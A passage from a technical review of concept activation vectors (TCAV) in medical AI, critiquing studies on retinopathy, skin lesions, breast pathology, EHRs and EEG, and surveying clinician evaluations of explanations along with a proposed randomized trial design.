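The archive contains only the first two kinds of photograph, and all three networks make the same predictions for them. The difference of means is (1, 1), and a step along it raises the logit of every lesion photograph in each network, so "lesion" has a TCAV score of 1 in all three, including the one that does not use lesions. Every resample of the archive will give the same result. ICON does not solve the problem either, because two variables that are always equal have no separate variance to divide.

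A few exceptions in the archive would make matching possible. Suppose 3 of 60 lesion photographs lack the marker and 3 of 60 healthy ones have it. The analyst can take the difference between the lesion and healthy means separately for photographs with and without the marker, then average the two differences. This gives the correct direction, (1, 0), for the lesion. But each difference depends heavily on three photographs, so the standard error is about 2.3 times that of the simple difference between all 60 lesion and all 60 healthy photographs.

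If the data contain no exceptions, someone has to create the missing photographs. Erasing the marker from a lesion photograph distinguishes the first network from the other two, and adding a marker to a healthy one distinguishes the second from the third. Neither edit requires drawing a lesion. The edits may leave traces, so the analyst should also erase a patch of the same size elsewhere in each photograph. If that changes the logit as much as erasing the marker does, the network may be reacting to the editing.

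## What concept vectors have shown about medical networks

Researchers who apply concept vectors to medical networks usually check the scores against what clinicians already know. If a sign that doctors associate with a disease gets a high score, the researchers count this in favour of both the network and the explanation. Scores that disagree with clinical knowledge are rarer and potentially more useful, because they may point to a fault in the network. The first medical application of TCAV produced both kinds of score.

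### A sign of the wrong grade

Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative). They tested signs that doctors use for grading, including microaneurysms and the scars left by laser treatment, and consulted one doctor about the results. For grade 4, the relevant signs had high scores and a sign with no diagnostic value had a low one.

For grade 1, microaneurysms correctly scored high. A concept labelled HMA, which the paper describes as aneurysms, also scored high, although it appears more often at grade 2. Kim and colleagues connected this with a known fault in the network, which often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor said she would like to reduce the weight the network gives HMA for grade 1.

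The score explains the over-grading less well than it seems to. A high score for grade 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the logit for grade 1, which by itself makes the network more likely to answer "mild". The step pushes the network towards over-grading only if it raises the logit for grade 2 by more. Suppose it raises the grade 1 logit by 1 and the grade 2 logit by 3, so that "moderate" gains 2 on "mild". Cutting the effect on grade 1 to 0, as the doctor suggested, would increase that gain to 3 and make over-grading worse. A more informative test would have measured how the difference between the two logits responds to HMA in the mild photographs that the network graded as moderate.

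The meaning of the label HMA is also uncertain. Ophthalmologists often use it for haemorrhages and microaneurysms together. If Kim and colleagues did too, the HMA concept overlaps with the microaneurysm concept, and part of HMA's high score may come from microaneurysms.

### Signs taken from the textbook

Dermatologists judge moles by a standard list of signs, such as a blue-whitish veil, which suggests melanoma, or a regular grid of brown lines, which suggests a harmless mole. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, tested whether a network uses these signs too. The network was an Inception v4 that the RECOD Lab in Brazil had trained on 9,640 images to distinguish melanoma, harmless moles and seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The concept examples came from two public collections with annotated signs, derm7pt (823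 usable images) and PH2 (200 images). The number of examples ranged from 25 to 690, depending on the sign and the collection.

Lucieri and colleagues trained 20 CAVs per concept at one layer. With derm7pt, signs of a harmless mole counted towards the harmless mole class and signs of melanoma counted against it. The pattern was reversed for the melanoma class. They concluded that the network uses disease-related concepts "in the correct way".

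The same pattern could appear in a network that encodes none of the signs. Lucieri and colleagues took their concept examples only from images of moles and melanomas, so the images with a veil and those without differ in their share of melanomas. Suppose a layer encodes only the diagnosis, as 1 for melanoma and 0 for a mole, and melanomas make up 60% of the images with a veil and 20% of those without. The difference between the two sets' mean activations is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which points towards melanoma. "Veil" would then have a TCAV score of 1 for melanoma and 0 for moles.

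The usual check, the vector's accuracy on test images, would not reveal the problem. A classifier that predicts a veil whenever the layer encodes melanoma would be right for 60% of the images with a veil and 80% of those without, or 70% on a balanced test set. Lucieri and colleagues also compared their scores with those of 50 vectors trained on random labels, but this would not reveal the problem either, because random labels are not correlated with the diagnosis. Any textbook sign could get the expected score in this way, because textbooks list signs that are more common in one diagnosis than in another.

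The results for seborrhoeic keratosis are harder to interpret. Its scores resembled those for melanoma, except for pigment networks in general. Lucieri and colleagues cite a dermatological study that found similar structures, including dots and blue-grey areas, in these growths. Alternatively, the vectors may mainly point away from harmless moles, which would raise the scores for both other classes. One could check this by computing each vector separately among melanomas and among moles.

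In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) also started from known associations. They trained three Inception-v3 networks to predict whether breast tumours carry the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and the protein HER2, all of which influence treatment. Pathologists normally test for these with special stains, but the networks used only routinely stained tissue.

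After discussions with breast pathologists, Gamble and colleagues chose six concepts with known or likely links to the three markers:

- high-grade tumour
- low-grade tumour
- lobular carcinoma, in which the cells often grow in lines
- carcinoma still confined to the milk ducts
- fibrous changes in the tissue around the tumour
- immune cells within the tumour.

They used at least 100 tissue patches per concept, trained 20 classifiers for each, and computed the scores on 500 patches per class. Low-grade tumour was associated with positive predictions for ER and PR, immune cells with negative predictions for ER, and high-grade tumour with negative predictions for PR. Low-grade and lobular tumours were associated with negative predictions for HER2. As in the earlier experiment with regression concept vectors for breast tissue, the results mostly confirmed what pathologists already believed.

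This agreement is weak evidence of how well a network works. The HER2 scores looked plausible even though the system for HER2 had an AUC of only 0.60 on whole slides, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.86 for ER.

Gamble and colleagues computed the vectors just before the final fully connected part of the networks. In a standard Inception-v3, only pooling and one weighted sum remain after that point. If their networks followed this design and they differentiated the logit, the earlier warning about the last layer applies, and scores strictly between 0 and 1 would reflect only disagreement among the 20 vectors.

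### Holding the outcome constant

An analyst can keep the diagnosis out of a concept vector by choosing examples and comparison cases with the same outcome. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) did this for several concepts in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*. Their recurrent network reads a patient's record hour by hour, updates its activations and predicts whether acute kidney injury will occur within 48 hours. The data covered 47,296 intensive-care patients and 70,770 variables, such as drugs and laboratory values. The network's AUC was 0.80.

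With clinical advice, Mincu and colleagues wrote rules to select the hospital stays for each concept.

| Concept | Examples | Comparison cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal function, then injury | No injury | Clear positive effect |
| NSAIDs (painkillers that can harm the kidneys) | NSAID, then injury | Injury without NSAID | Small, unclear effect |
| Antibiotics (a stand-in for infection) | Antibiotic, then injury | Injury without antibiotic | Some effect |
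| Sex | Women with injury | Men with injury | No significant vector |

The first concept is deliberately circular and serves only to check that the method works. For the NSAIDs, everyone in both groups developed a kidney injury, so the vector could not just be separating injured patients from healthy ones. Mincu and colleagues also matched the groups on characteristics such as age and length of stay.

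Under these stricter conditions, the textbook effect of NSAIDs almost disappeared. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the vector may represent the drugs poorly or that the network may respond to them only slightly. The vectors for antibiotics classified only 61% to 65% of cases correctly. The results for skin lesions are clearer, but they might be less clear if every comparison were between lesions with the same diagnosis.

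Mincu and colleagues also measured whether a concept was appearing in a patient's record over time. If **a**ₜ is the activation at time t and d is a delay, usually 24 hours, they computed

presence = (**a**ₜ − **a**ₜ₋d)·**v** / ‖**a**ₜ − **a**ₜ₋d‖

This measure is the cosine between the recent change in activation and the concept's direction. It rises when the patient's state moves towards the concept, even if the network's prediction does not depend on that direction, so it was reported separately from conceptual sensitivity.

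When one patient received an NSAID, the presence of the NSAID concept rose and the network raised a false alarm. This suggests that the network may have overreacted to the drug. Researchers can test such a hypothesis by deleting the drug's entry from the health record and running the network again, which is much easier than removing a lesion from a photograph.

For another patient, who was on antibiotics, Mincu and colleagues did compare the effects of removing individual entries. The antibiotic vancomycin was among the ten entries with the largest gradients, but not among the ten whose removal had the largest effects. The presence of the antibiotics concept rose only later, closer to the kidney injury. The concept vector therefore seems to have followed the patient's general condition more than the drug.

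The method was first tested on artificial records with a known answer. Two hidden concepts each affected five of ten measurements and one of two labels. As expected, the prediction of the second label responded only to the second concept. This check is useful but easy, because the two concepts shared no measurements, whereas clinical concepts often do.

### Concepts that should not matter

Testing concepts that should be irrelevant is one way to look for faults. Mincu and colleagues tested sex because an earlier network of the same design had performed worse for women. They found no vector that distinguished the sexes significantly better than chance, and their network performed about equally well for both. They rightly did not conclude that the network ignores sex, since the patients may have been too varied or the time window may have missed the relevant differences.

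In *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024) tested more concepts of this kind. Their network, XceptionTime, classifies one-minute electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal with 85.1% accuracy. Three concepts were patterns typical of epilepsy, such as sharp spikes. Three others should not have mattered: eye movements, measurement artefacts and ordinary background activity. They also tested frequency bands, age and sex. Each concept had 75 samples, with a third reserved for testing the classifier, and they drew new samples 100 times.

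The epileptic patterns had significant scores at all four layers tested. The other three patterns had no significant scores in the earlier layers, but a few had high scores in the last ones. Brenner and colleagues accept the first result as confirmation. To explain the high scores in the last layers, they suggest that the samples may have contained overlapping events and that the vectors were less accurate there. These explanations are reasonable, but overlapping events could also have affected the scores for epileptic patterns. If researchers raise such doubts only about unwelcome results, their findings will almost inevitably agree with clinical expectations.

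Some results also depended on the comparison set. With random recordings as the reference, only the two slowest frequency bands, delta and theta, had significant scores. When Brenner and colleagues compared the bands with one another, delta was no longer significant, and three faster bands had high scores at some layers. Only theta was significant in both analyses. Using a different explanation method, they had found that an earlier network of theirs also relied strongly on theta activity.

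Brenner and colleagues also repeated the test of individual patterns with recordings from their own hospital, in which one epileptologist had labelled the events of 45 patients. Sharp spikes again scored consistently high. This check, which few of the other studies included, makes it less likely that the result came from the first hospital's equipment or labels. In one analysis of the new data, however, eye movements were significant at three of the four layers.

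The scores also suggested that age influenced the network. Brenner and colleagues note that the training set contained slightly more elderly than young patients. This imbalance would not teach a network to associate age with abnormality unless abnormal recordings were more common in one age group or recordings from older people resembled abnormal ones. The classifiers for age were also very inaccurate, so the scores may be meaningless. A more direct test would be to compare the network's errors on normal recordings from older and younger patients.

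### Clusters in place of chosen concepts

Letting a program propose the concepts is another way to find something unexpected. Gamble and colleagues used a separate network to sort tumour patches into 25 clusters of similar appearance. Five pathologists then described ten patches from each cluster without knowing what the biomarker networks had predicted, so the predictions could not influence their descriptions.

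Two clusters contained mucin, the main component of mucus. The networks mostly predicted that these tumours lacked ER and PR, although most mucinous tumours have both. Gamble and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such tumours, or that the special stains vary in mucinous tissue. They also suggest a possible new association between fatty tissue and the markers, because several clusters with a lot of fatty tissue had positive predictions for ER and PR and negative ones for HER2. The evidence is mixed, since another fatty cluster had negative predictions for all three markers.

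TCAV could not have revealed either pattern, because neither mucin nor fat was among the six concepts. Gamble and colleagues recommend using clusters to form hypotheses and TCAV to test them. They did not report a TCAV test for mucin, which would have been an obvious next step.

Janik, Dodd and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model*, used clusters of image pieces as the concepts. The network, a U-Net, labelled every pixel of an image as left ventricle, right ventricle, heart muscle or background. The magnetic resonance images (MRI) came from 100 people, 20 with each of four heart conditions and 20 who were healthy. A program cut each image into up to five pieces and grouped the pieces into 65 clusters by their activations. Janik and colleagues then computed a CAV for each cluster and a TCAV score for each of the five groups.

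Janik and colleagues obtained significant scores for 33 clusters. Within a cluster, the highest and lowest scores differed by only 3.4% on average. They conclude that the clusters represent the anatomy of the heart more than its diseases. This is to be expected, because the network was not trained to recognise disease and has no output for it. The scores can therefore only describe how its labelling of pixels responds in images from each group.

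The largest difference, 25%, was in a cluster that partly represents the right ventricle. Its scores were 0.49 for people who had had a heart attack and between 0.23 and 0.26 for two of the other groups. With 33 clusters and five groups, some large differences are likely to arise by chance. Janik and colleagues also discarded clusters for which no image had a positive sensitivity, and so removed the scores that would have indicated a consistent negative effect.

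Clustering reduces the work for clinicians and the influence of their expectations, but someone still has to interpret the clusters. One cluster consisted of slices from a single patient. Janik and colleagues call for clinical validation of the concepts. According to them, an earlier study by Clough and colleagues provided clinically meaningful explanations by applying TCAV to a network that detects heart disease.

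### Redrawing an X-ray along a concept vector

A radiologist can learn from a score that a concept matters to the network, but not what the network treats as that concept. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, tried to make concepts visible with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. Adding a finding's CAV to the list before reconstruction should produce a counterfactual image, which shows how the X-ray would look if the finding were more pronounced. Subtracting the CAV should make the finding less pronounced.

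Each vector was computed from 250 chest X-rays with a diagnostic label and 250 without it. The labels also served as the concepts, so the vector for an enlarged heart came from X-rays labelled "cardiomegaly", the medical name for that condition. Moving along this vector visibly enlarged or shrank the heart in the image.

To test the images, the researchers marked the pixels that changed and compared them with boxes drawn around the finding. They divided the area the two share by the total area they cover together, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The baseline, Latent Shift, changes the image according to the gradient of a diagnostic network. The table compares its results with those for averaged CAVs from one of the two datasets.

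| Finding | Latent Shift | Averaged CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

The CAVs did better only for an enlarged heart. Maksudov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder reconstructs small features poorly. They also note that the heart is always in roughly the same place, while other findings can appear in different parts of the lungs. It is not obvious how a single direction could represent a nodule that might be anywhere.

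Averaging many concept vectors gave more stable results. For collapsed lung tissue, individual vectors from the same dataset had an average cosine similarity of at most 0.27, compared with 0.97 for averaged vectors. Averaged vectors from the two datasets had a similarity of 0.41, which is far above chance but still corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees.

The autoencoder in this experiment only learned to reconstruct X-rays, so its images show what tends to accompany a label in the data, which may include a pacemaker or a patient's posture. Finding out what a diagnostic network uses would require giving it the altered X-rays and recording how its predictions change. Latent Shift is more closely tied to a diagnosis because it uses the gradient of the network that makes the diagnosis.

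### What agreement with the textbook rules out

Suppose researchers test eight signs, and every score falls on the expected side of 0.5. If the vectors were independent noise, this would happen only once in 256 times, so the result is good evidence against that explanation. But vectors that merely follow the diagnosis would give the same result, so it cannot show whether the vectors represent the signs themselves.

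The analyst's choice of concepts makes the problem worse. If all the concepts come from a textbook, the resulting list will look like the textbook even when the network relies mainly on something else. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) calls concept attribution "more objective" than methods in which a network generates a written explanation, but this may apply only to the computation, since a person still chooses the concepts.

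People can make the same mistake with heatmaps. *Development of an automated, reliable, and clinically meaningful artificial intelligence (AI) tool* (2026) applied GradCAM to three networks that diagnose heart disease from MRI. The maps mostly highlighted the heart muscle, and the paper says this supports the view that the networks relied on plausible regions. But a network would also find many misleading cues in the heart, such as differences in image contrast between scanners.

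A better test would compare two networks whose concept scores should differ. For skin lesions, researchers could train one network on images in which veils are equally common in moles and melanomas, and another on images in which veils indicate melanoma. They would then compute the "veil" score for both networks using the same concept set. A faithful method should find a clear effect only in the second network. If both scores are high, the vector probably reflects the diagnosis.

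Clinicians could also write down the scores they expect before seeing the results, because an expert who has already seen a score can often think of a medical reason for it. In the retinopathy and health-record studies, a single clinician assessed the findings.

None of these papers reports that anyone changed a network because of a concept score. Gamble and colleagues note that another group, using a different network and explanation method, had highlighted many of the same tissue features. This agreement makes the associations more credible as facts about tumours, but it does not show that the scores describe these networks correctly. The work on ink marks in skin photographs went further, because the researchers added ink to images and observed how the prediction changed.

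For retinopathy, Kim and colleagues could first have compared how often the network over-graded mild cases with and without HMA, which would have required no new images. If the rates were equal, HMA would be an unlikely cause of the errors. If over-grading were much more common with HMA, they could then have retrained the network with more mild cases that show HMA and seen whether the errors became less frequent.

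## Whether clinicians and other experts benefit from the explanations

Studies of experts measure at least five outcomes: whether experts like an explanation, understand it, trust the network more, make better decisions, and can still reject the network's advice when it is wrong. An explanation can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia and displays high scores for several familiar signs. A radiologist may like the display, understand it and trust the network more, but if the patient does not have pneumonia, the display makes her more likely to miss the error.

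### Fifty-one studies of medical images

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to 17 November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. The most common reason for rejecting an article at the last stage was that no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Of the 51 studies, 37 used attribution methods such as saliency maps, six used concept-based explanations and, by the review's count, three used TCAV.

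Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten evaluators. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design, and give a low rating only to studies with at least 20. They report 31 high, 13 moderate and 8 low ratings, which add up to 52, so they seem to have counted one study twice.

The table gives the results of the studies that had a dedicated measure for each outcome.

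| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the advice is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results are good for clinicians' stated opinions of explanations but poor for safety, which few studies tested. The row for decisions looks better than it should because it combines two comparisons. Some studies compared clinicians who had AI advice and an explanation with clinicians who had only the advice, while others compared them with clinicians who had no AI.

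In a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, according to the review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with a network's prediction (87.7%), and finally with a SmoothGrad saliency map as well (88.5%). Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects, but the prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points, and the map's contribution was not statistically significant. Because the neurosurgeons saw the map last, the remaining 0.8 points could also be due to another look at the scan.

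### The three studies counted as TCAV

Only one of the three TCAV studies clearly showed clinicians TCAV scores. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed no TCAV scores in *CheXplain*, and their paper mentions TCAV only in connection with another group's search tool. They designed an interface for a network that labels findings on chest X-rays. The network produced the labels, and the comparison images came from a public dataset. The researchers wrote the rest of the explanatory material by hand, and a radiologist checked it.

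Six people tested the interface: three paediatricians, an internist and two medical students. Before using it, five of them could not explain how the AI had arrived at its results. Afterwards, all six said that the AI had compared the X-ray with normal and abnormal images and with the patient's earlier images.

Xie and colleagues count this as a more accurate understanding. But the network takes only a single X-ray, so it cannot have used the patient's earlier images. The interface displayed those images for comparison, and at least two participants explicitly treated them as part of the AI's analysis. The participants had more to say about the network after using the interface, but some of it was false. A questionnaire about how well they understood the AI would probably not have revealed these errors.

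The study's most useful result is the distinction between explanation and justification. An explanation describes how the network reached its answer, and a justification gives outside evidence that the answer is right, such as an earlier scan or the frequency of the disease. Xie and colleagues surveyed 39 referring physicians (doctors who send patients for X-rays) and 38 radiologists, then developed the interface with three doctors. They concluded that radiologists need more explanation and referring physicians need more justification. A TCAV score is purely an explanation, so it may not answer a referring physician's question.

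The second study, *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023), uses a network that classifies suspicious areas in prostate scans. AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, described a version presented at a conference that laid a colour map over the scan and justified each prediction with imaging features from PI-RADS, the standard system for grading such areas.

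In a study with seven readers, Ud Din and colleagues report positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of PI-RADS scoring. This is the most encouraging result of the three because it includes a measure of performance. But if the readers saw the named features and map that AuntMinnie describes, the benefit could have come from either one or from the prediction itself, so the result would not show that TCAV scores help. Diagnostic Imaging, another trade publication, quotes the researchers' suggestion that feedback on the features may help readers spot obvious misclassifications. The review does not list the study among those that tested this.

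### Five gastroenterologists and a plot of TCAV scores

In the third study, clinicians did see real TCAV scores. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify endoscopy images as normal or abnormal. They computed TCAV scores for two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument". "Polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, and "instrument" was not significant for either class.

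Five experienced gastroenterologists, all familiar with machine learning, answered a questionnaire about the TCAV plot and several other explanations. These included concept relevance propagation (CRP), which draws a separate heatmap for each concept, and a matrix showing which concepts matter for groups of similar images. The participants made no diagnoses, and there was no comparison group.

| Participant | TCAV scores | GradCAM heatmaps | Preferred explanation |
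|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Positive | GradCAM |
| 2 | Positive | Positive | Concept matrix |
| 3 | Negative | Mixed | GradCAM or CRP, depending on the purpose |
| 4 | Negative | Negative | None |
| 5 | Positive | Positive | GradCAM, CRP and TCAV together |

Three of the five gastroenterologists liked the TCAV scores, but none chose them as the only explanation. Their answers do not support the claim in Ud Din and colleagues' review that they preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones. The review also lists this study and CheXplain among those that explicitly measured decisions, although neither compared diagnoses made with and without an explanation. Its table has 34 studies in the row for decisions, but that row is less reliable than it appears if other entries contain similar errors.

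The participants' approval is also hard to interpret because of how the scores were calculated. Storås and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of a ResNet152. In the standard design, this layer is so close to the output that each CAV's score can only be 0 or 1. The scores for "polyp" matched what the doctors expected, but a concept with a tiny influence could have produced the same plot.

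The result for "instrument" may even have been misleading. Storås and colleagues cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. The network's accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while its accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. This suggests that the network uses instruments as evidence that an image is normal. The pasted instruments may have hidden some polyps or left traces, so the test is not conclusive. One participant thought the TCAV scores were useful for checking whether the network relies on the right patterns. If the effect of instruments is real, a doctor who used the plot this way would have been falsely reassured.

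Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for the clinic but can help developers. Similarly, the participant who wanted no explanations during procedures thought they would be more useful to scientists than to clinicians.

### Searching and learning with concepts

Experts can also use concept vectors as tools, without reading any scores. In 2019, Cai and colleagues built a search tool for pathologists that retrieves similar tissue images from past patients. Xie and colleagues describe it as similar to TCAV, because it lets pathologists search by concepts they define themselves. Pathologists could also refine a search by selecting a region or an example image. In tests, they preferred the version with these refinement tools to an ordinary search interface. They found its results more useful for diagnosis and trusted the algorithm more, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.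 Because that version combined concepts with the other tools, these benefits can't be attributed to the concepts alone.

A bad concept vector is easier to notice in a tool that uses it to search for images than in a list of scores. A pathologist who asks for images with larger nuclei can see whether the nuclei in the results are larger, but she can't check the vector this way from a TCAV score of 0.9.

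The best-known test outside medicine involved chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for concept vectors that were unusual by the standards of human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried puzzles that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

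Testing experts on new problems is much better than asking them whether they learned something, but the study had no control group that practised on ordinary puzzles or studied AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen ones. The grandmasters may have improved through practice, or by getting used to AlphaZero's general style, instead of learning the particular concepts. They learned from moves, without seeing the vectors or any names for them, so the study provides little evidence on whether experts benefit from concept scores.

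### Evidence from other concept explanations

In the largest clinical test of concept explanations, Bashir and colleagues (2025) studied a system for ultrasound scans of fetal growth with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The system did not use CAVs. The review classes it as a concept bottleneck model and rates the study's risk of bias as low. The system's explanations covered anatomical landmarks and image quality. Clinicians judged the explanations that outlined anatomical structures useful in 72.4% of cases.

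This kind of explanation can lead directly to an action: if the system reports that a landmark is missing from the image, the sonographer can take another image. A doctor can't work out what to do next from a high TCAV score for a sign. However, the review lists the study only under understanding and usefulness, which is not evidence that clinicians measured fetuses more accurately or caught more of the system's errors.

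*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) compared several explanation methods on 60 chest X-rays, 40 of them with cancer. One radiologist with more than ten years of experience scored each explanation from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The attribution methods GradCAM, LIME and SHAP mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear areas of the lung or areas outside it. The researchers' own concept bottleneck model, whose concepts radiologists had helped to choose, scored higher.

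These scores measure plausibility, which gives concepts chosen by radiologists an obvious advantage. The attribution methods also explained a different network, so the study doesn't show whether those methods gave bad explanations or good explanations of a bad network. The study also relies on one person's judgement.

In the doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) also measured trust and performance. Sonographers estimated the age of fetuses in stages, eventually with both a network's estimates and its explanations. The explanations used prototypes, which are typical examples that the network had learned. Some sonographers found the explanations helpful and others did not. Nicolson concludes that explanations can reduce both trust and performance when they do not match the way users make the decision themselves.

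An accurate explanation from concept vectors could also lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis if the network recognised the disease by an unfamiliar sign. One of the gastroenterologists raised the same concern about heatmaps.

### The record of saliency maps

Many more clinicians have evaluated saliency maps than concept scores, and the maps do well in surveys. The review cites Karagoz and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 97 clinicians and found high ratings for understanding and trust. But the review also cites Wysocki and colleagues (2025), who tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output and found that they often overestimated their understanding.

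Studies of clinicians' decisions have had less favourable results, especially the larger studies. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with GradCAM maps while they were treating patients with suspected COVID-19, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. They found the more detailed versions harder to understand, trusted the system no more, and made less accurate diagnoses. Some smaller studies found improvements, but two of them had only nine and four clinicians, and the review rates their risk of bias as high.

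In their review, Ud Din and colleagues consider concept-based explanations more promising, partly because of two studies of prostate scans. The ten radiologists in a 2024 study by Gulum and colleagues rated attribution maps poorly for understanding, trust and usefulness, while Hamm and colleagues reported good results with PI-RADS features. Ud Din and colleagues infer that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one.

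The contrast is suggestive, but no study compared the two types of explanation using the same radiologists, scans and network. The radiologists in Gulum and colleagues' study complained mainly that the maps marked the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues' system also displayed a colour map, so its better results may come from more accurate localisation, a better network or a clearer interface. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to show both types of explanation for the same predictions.

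The review also favours explanations based on examples. Its strongest evidence for these is a study by Mertes and colleagues (2022) with 118 participants. The review includes these participants in its total of 861 clinicians, but they were not medical experts, as the study's title indicates.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. An explanation could reduce this bias by exposing a bad reason for the advice, or increase it by making a wrong answer look well founded. None of the six studies that tested specifically for automation bias used TCAV.

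The closest study is by Gallée and colleagues (2024), who showed six clinicians scores for named attributes of an image together with prototypes. According to the review by Ud Din and colleagues, these explanations made the clinicians more confident in the network's predictions, including the wrong ones. The study is small and its explanations combined concepts with examples, but it is evidence against the review's conclusion that concept-based and example-based methods avoid the complacency associated with saliency maps. Ud Din and colleagues discuss the study under attribution methods, which makes the conflict easy to miss.

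A larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) had a similar result. Across 2,760 mammogram decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so the review left the study out of its main analysis. This matters less for studying automation bias, because readers respond to what is on the screen whether or not a network produced it. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), doctors did not look at explanations more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

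A TCAV score describes a whole class, so a doctor would see the same score beside every melanoma diagnosis and could not use it to tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. She would need a local measure, such as the integrated conceptual sensitivity of Schrouff and colleagues, but even that gave their participants no significant benefit on images that the network misclassified.

The only two positive results for safety came from a group led by Cabitza, which changed how clinicians received the advice. In one study, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 saw similar past cases instead of a saliency map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs make clinicians compare alternatives. Researchers could present concept scores the same way, by listing the signs that pushed the network towards melanoma next to those that pushed it towards a harmless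 mole.

### A trial of advice with and without concept scores

To find out whether concept scores help, researchers would need to compare advice with concept scores against the same advice alone. Take a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. The trial would use archived photographs with biopsy results, so that no patient is at risk and the correct answers are known. It would assign dermatologists at random to one of three groups:

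- The first sees only the network's advice.
- The second also sees local concept scores for the photograph.
- The third sees the same display, but with the scores of another patient who got the same advice.

The third group is a control for the display itself, since any list of medical terms may make a reader slow down or trust the network more. If the second group does better than the third, the reason must be that the scores contain information about the case. Each dermatologist should stay in one group, because someone who has seen concept scores may keep looking for the same signs after the scores are gone.

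When a trial includes wrong advice, it would be better to use the network's real errors than to reverse some of its correct answers, though reversing them would be simpler. The network's real scores would contradict the reversed answers and make them too easy to spot, while invented scores would test only the researchers' skill at inventing them. The researchers could add errors from a second network trained to rely on a shortcut, such as dermatologists' ink marks. If the vectors are faithful, "ink" will have a high score, which gives an attentive reader a good reason to reject the advice. The researchers should confirm that the vectors are faithful by editing photographs before the trial starts. Otherwise, if readers accept the wrong advice, bad vectors could be a cause as well as the readers themselves.

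The results for right and wrong advice must be separate, as an invented example shows.

| | Readers correct, advice right | Readers correct, advice wrong | Overall, network right 90% of the time | Overall, network right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 78.5% |
| With concept scores | 98% | 25% | 90.7% | 76.1% |

With a network that is right 90% of the time, the scores raise overall accuracy by 1.2 points, and a trial that reported only this number would count as a success. Yet readers catch far fewer of the network's errors. In a hospital with different cameras or patients, where the network is right only 70% of the time, the same scores lower overall accuracy by 2.4 points. If q is the share of cases in which the advice is right, the scores help overall only if

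0.03q > 0.15(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 0.83.

The example also indicates how many readers such a trial needs. Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise from 40% to 55% in correct decisions when the advice is wrong, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If all decisions were independent, the number of wrong-advice decisions per group would be

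n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170

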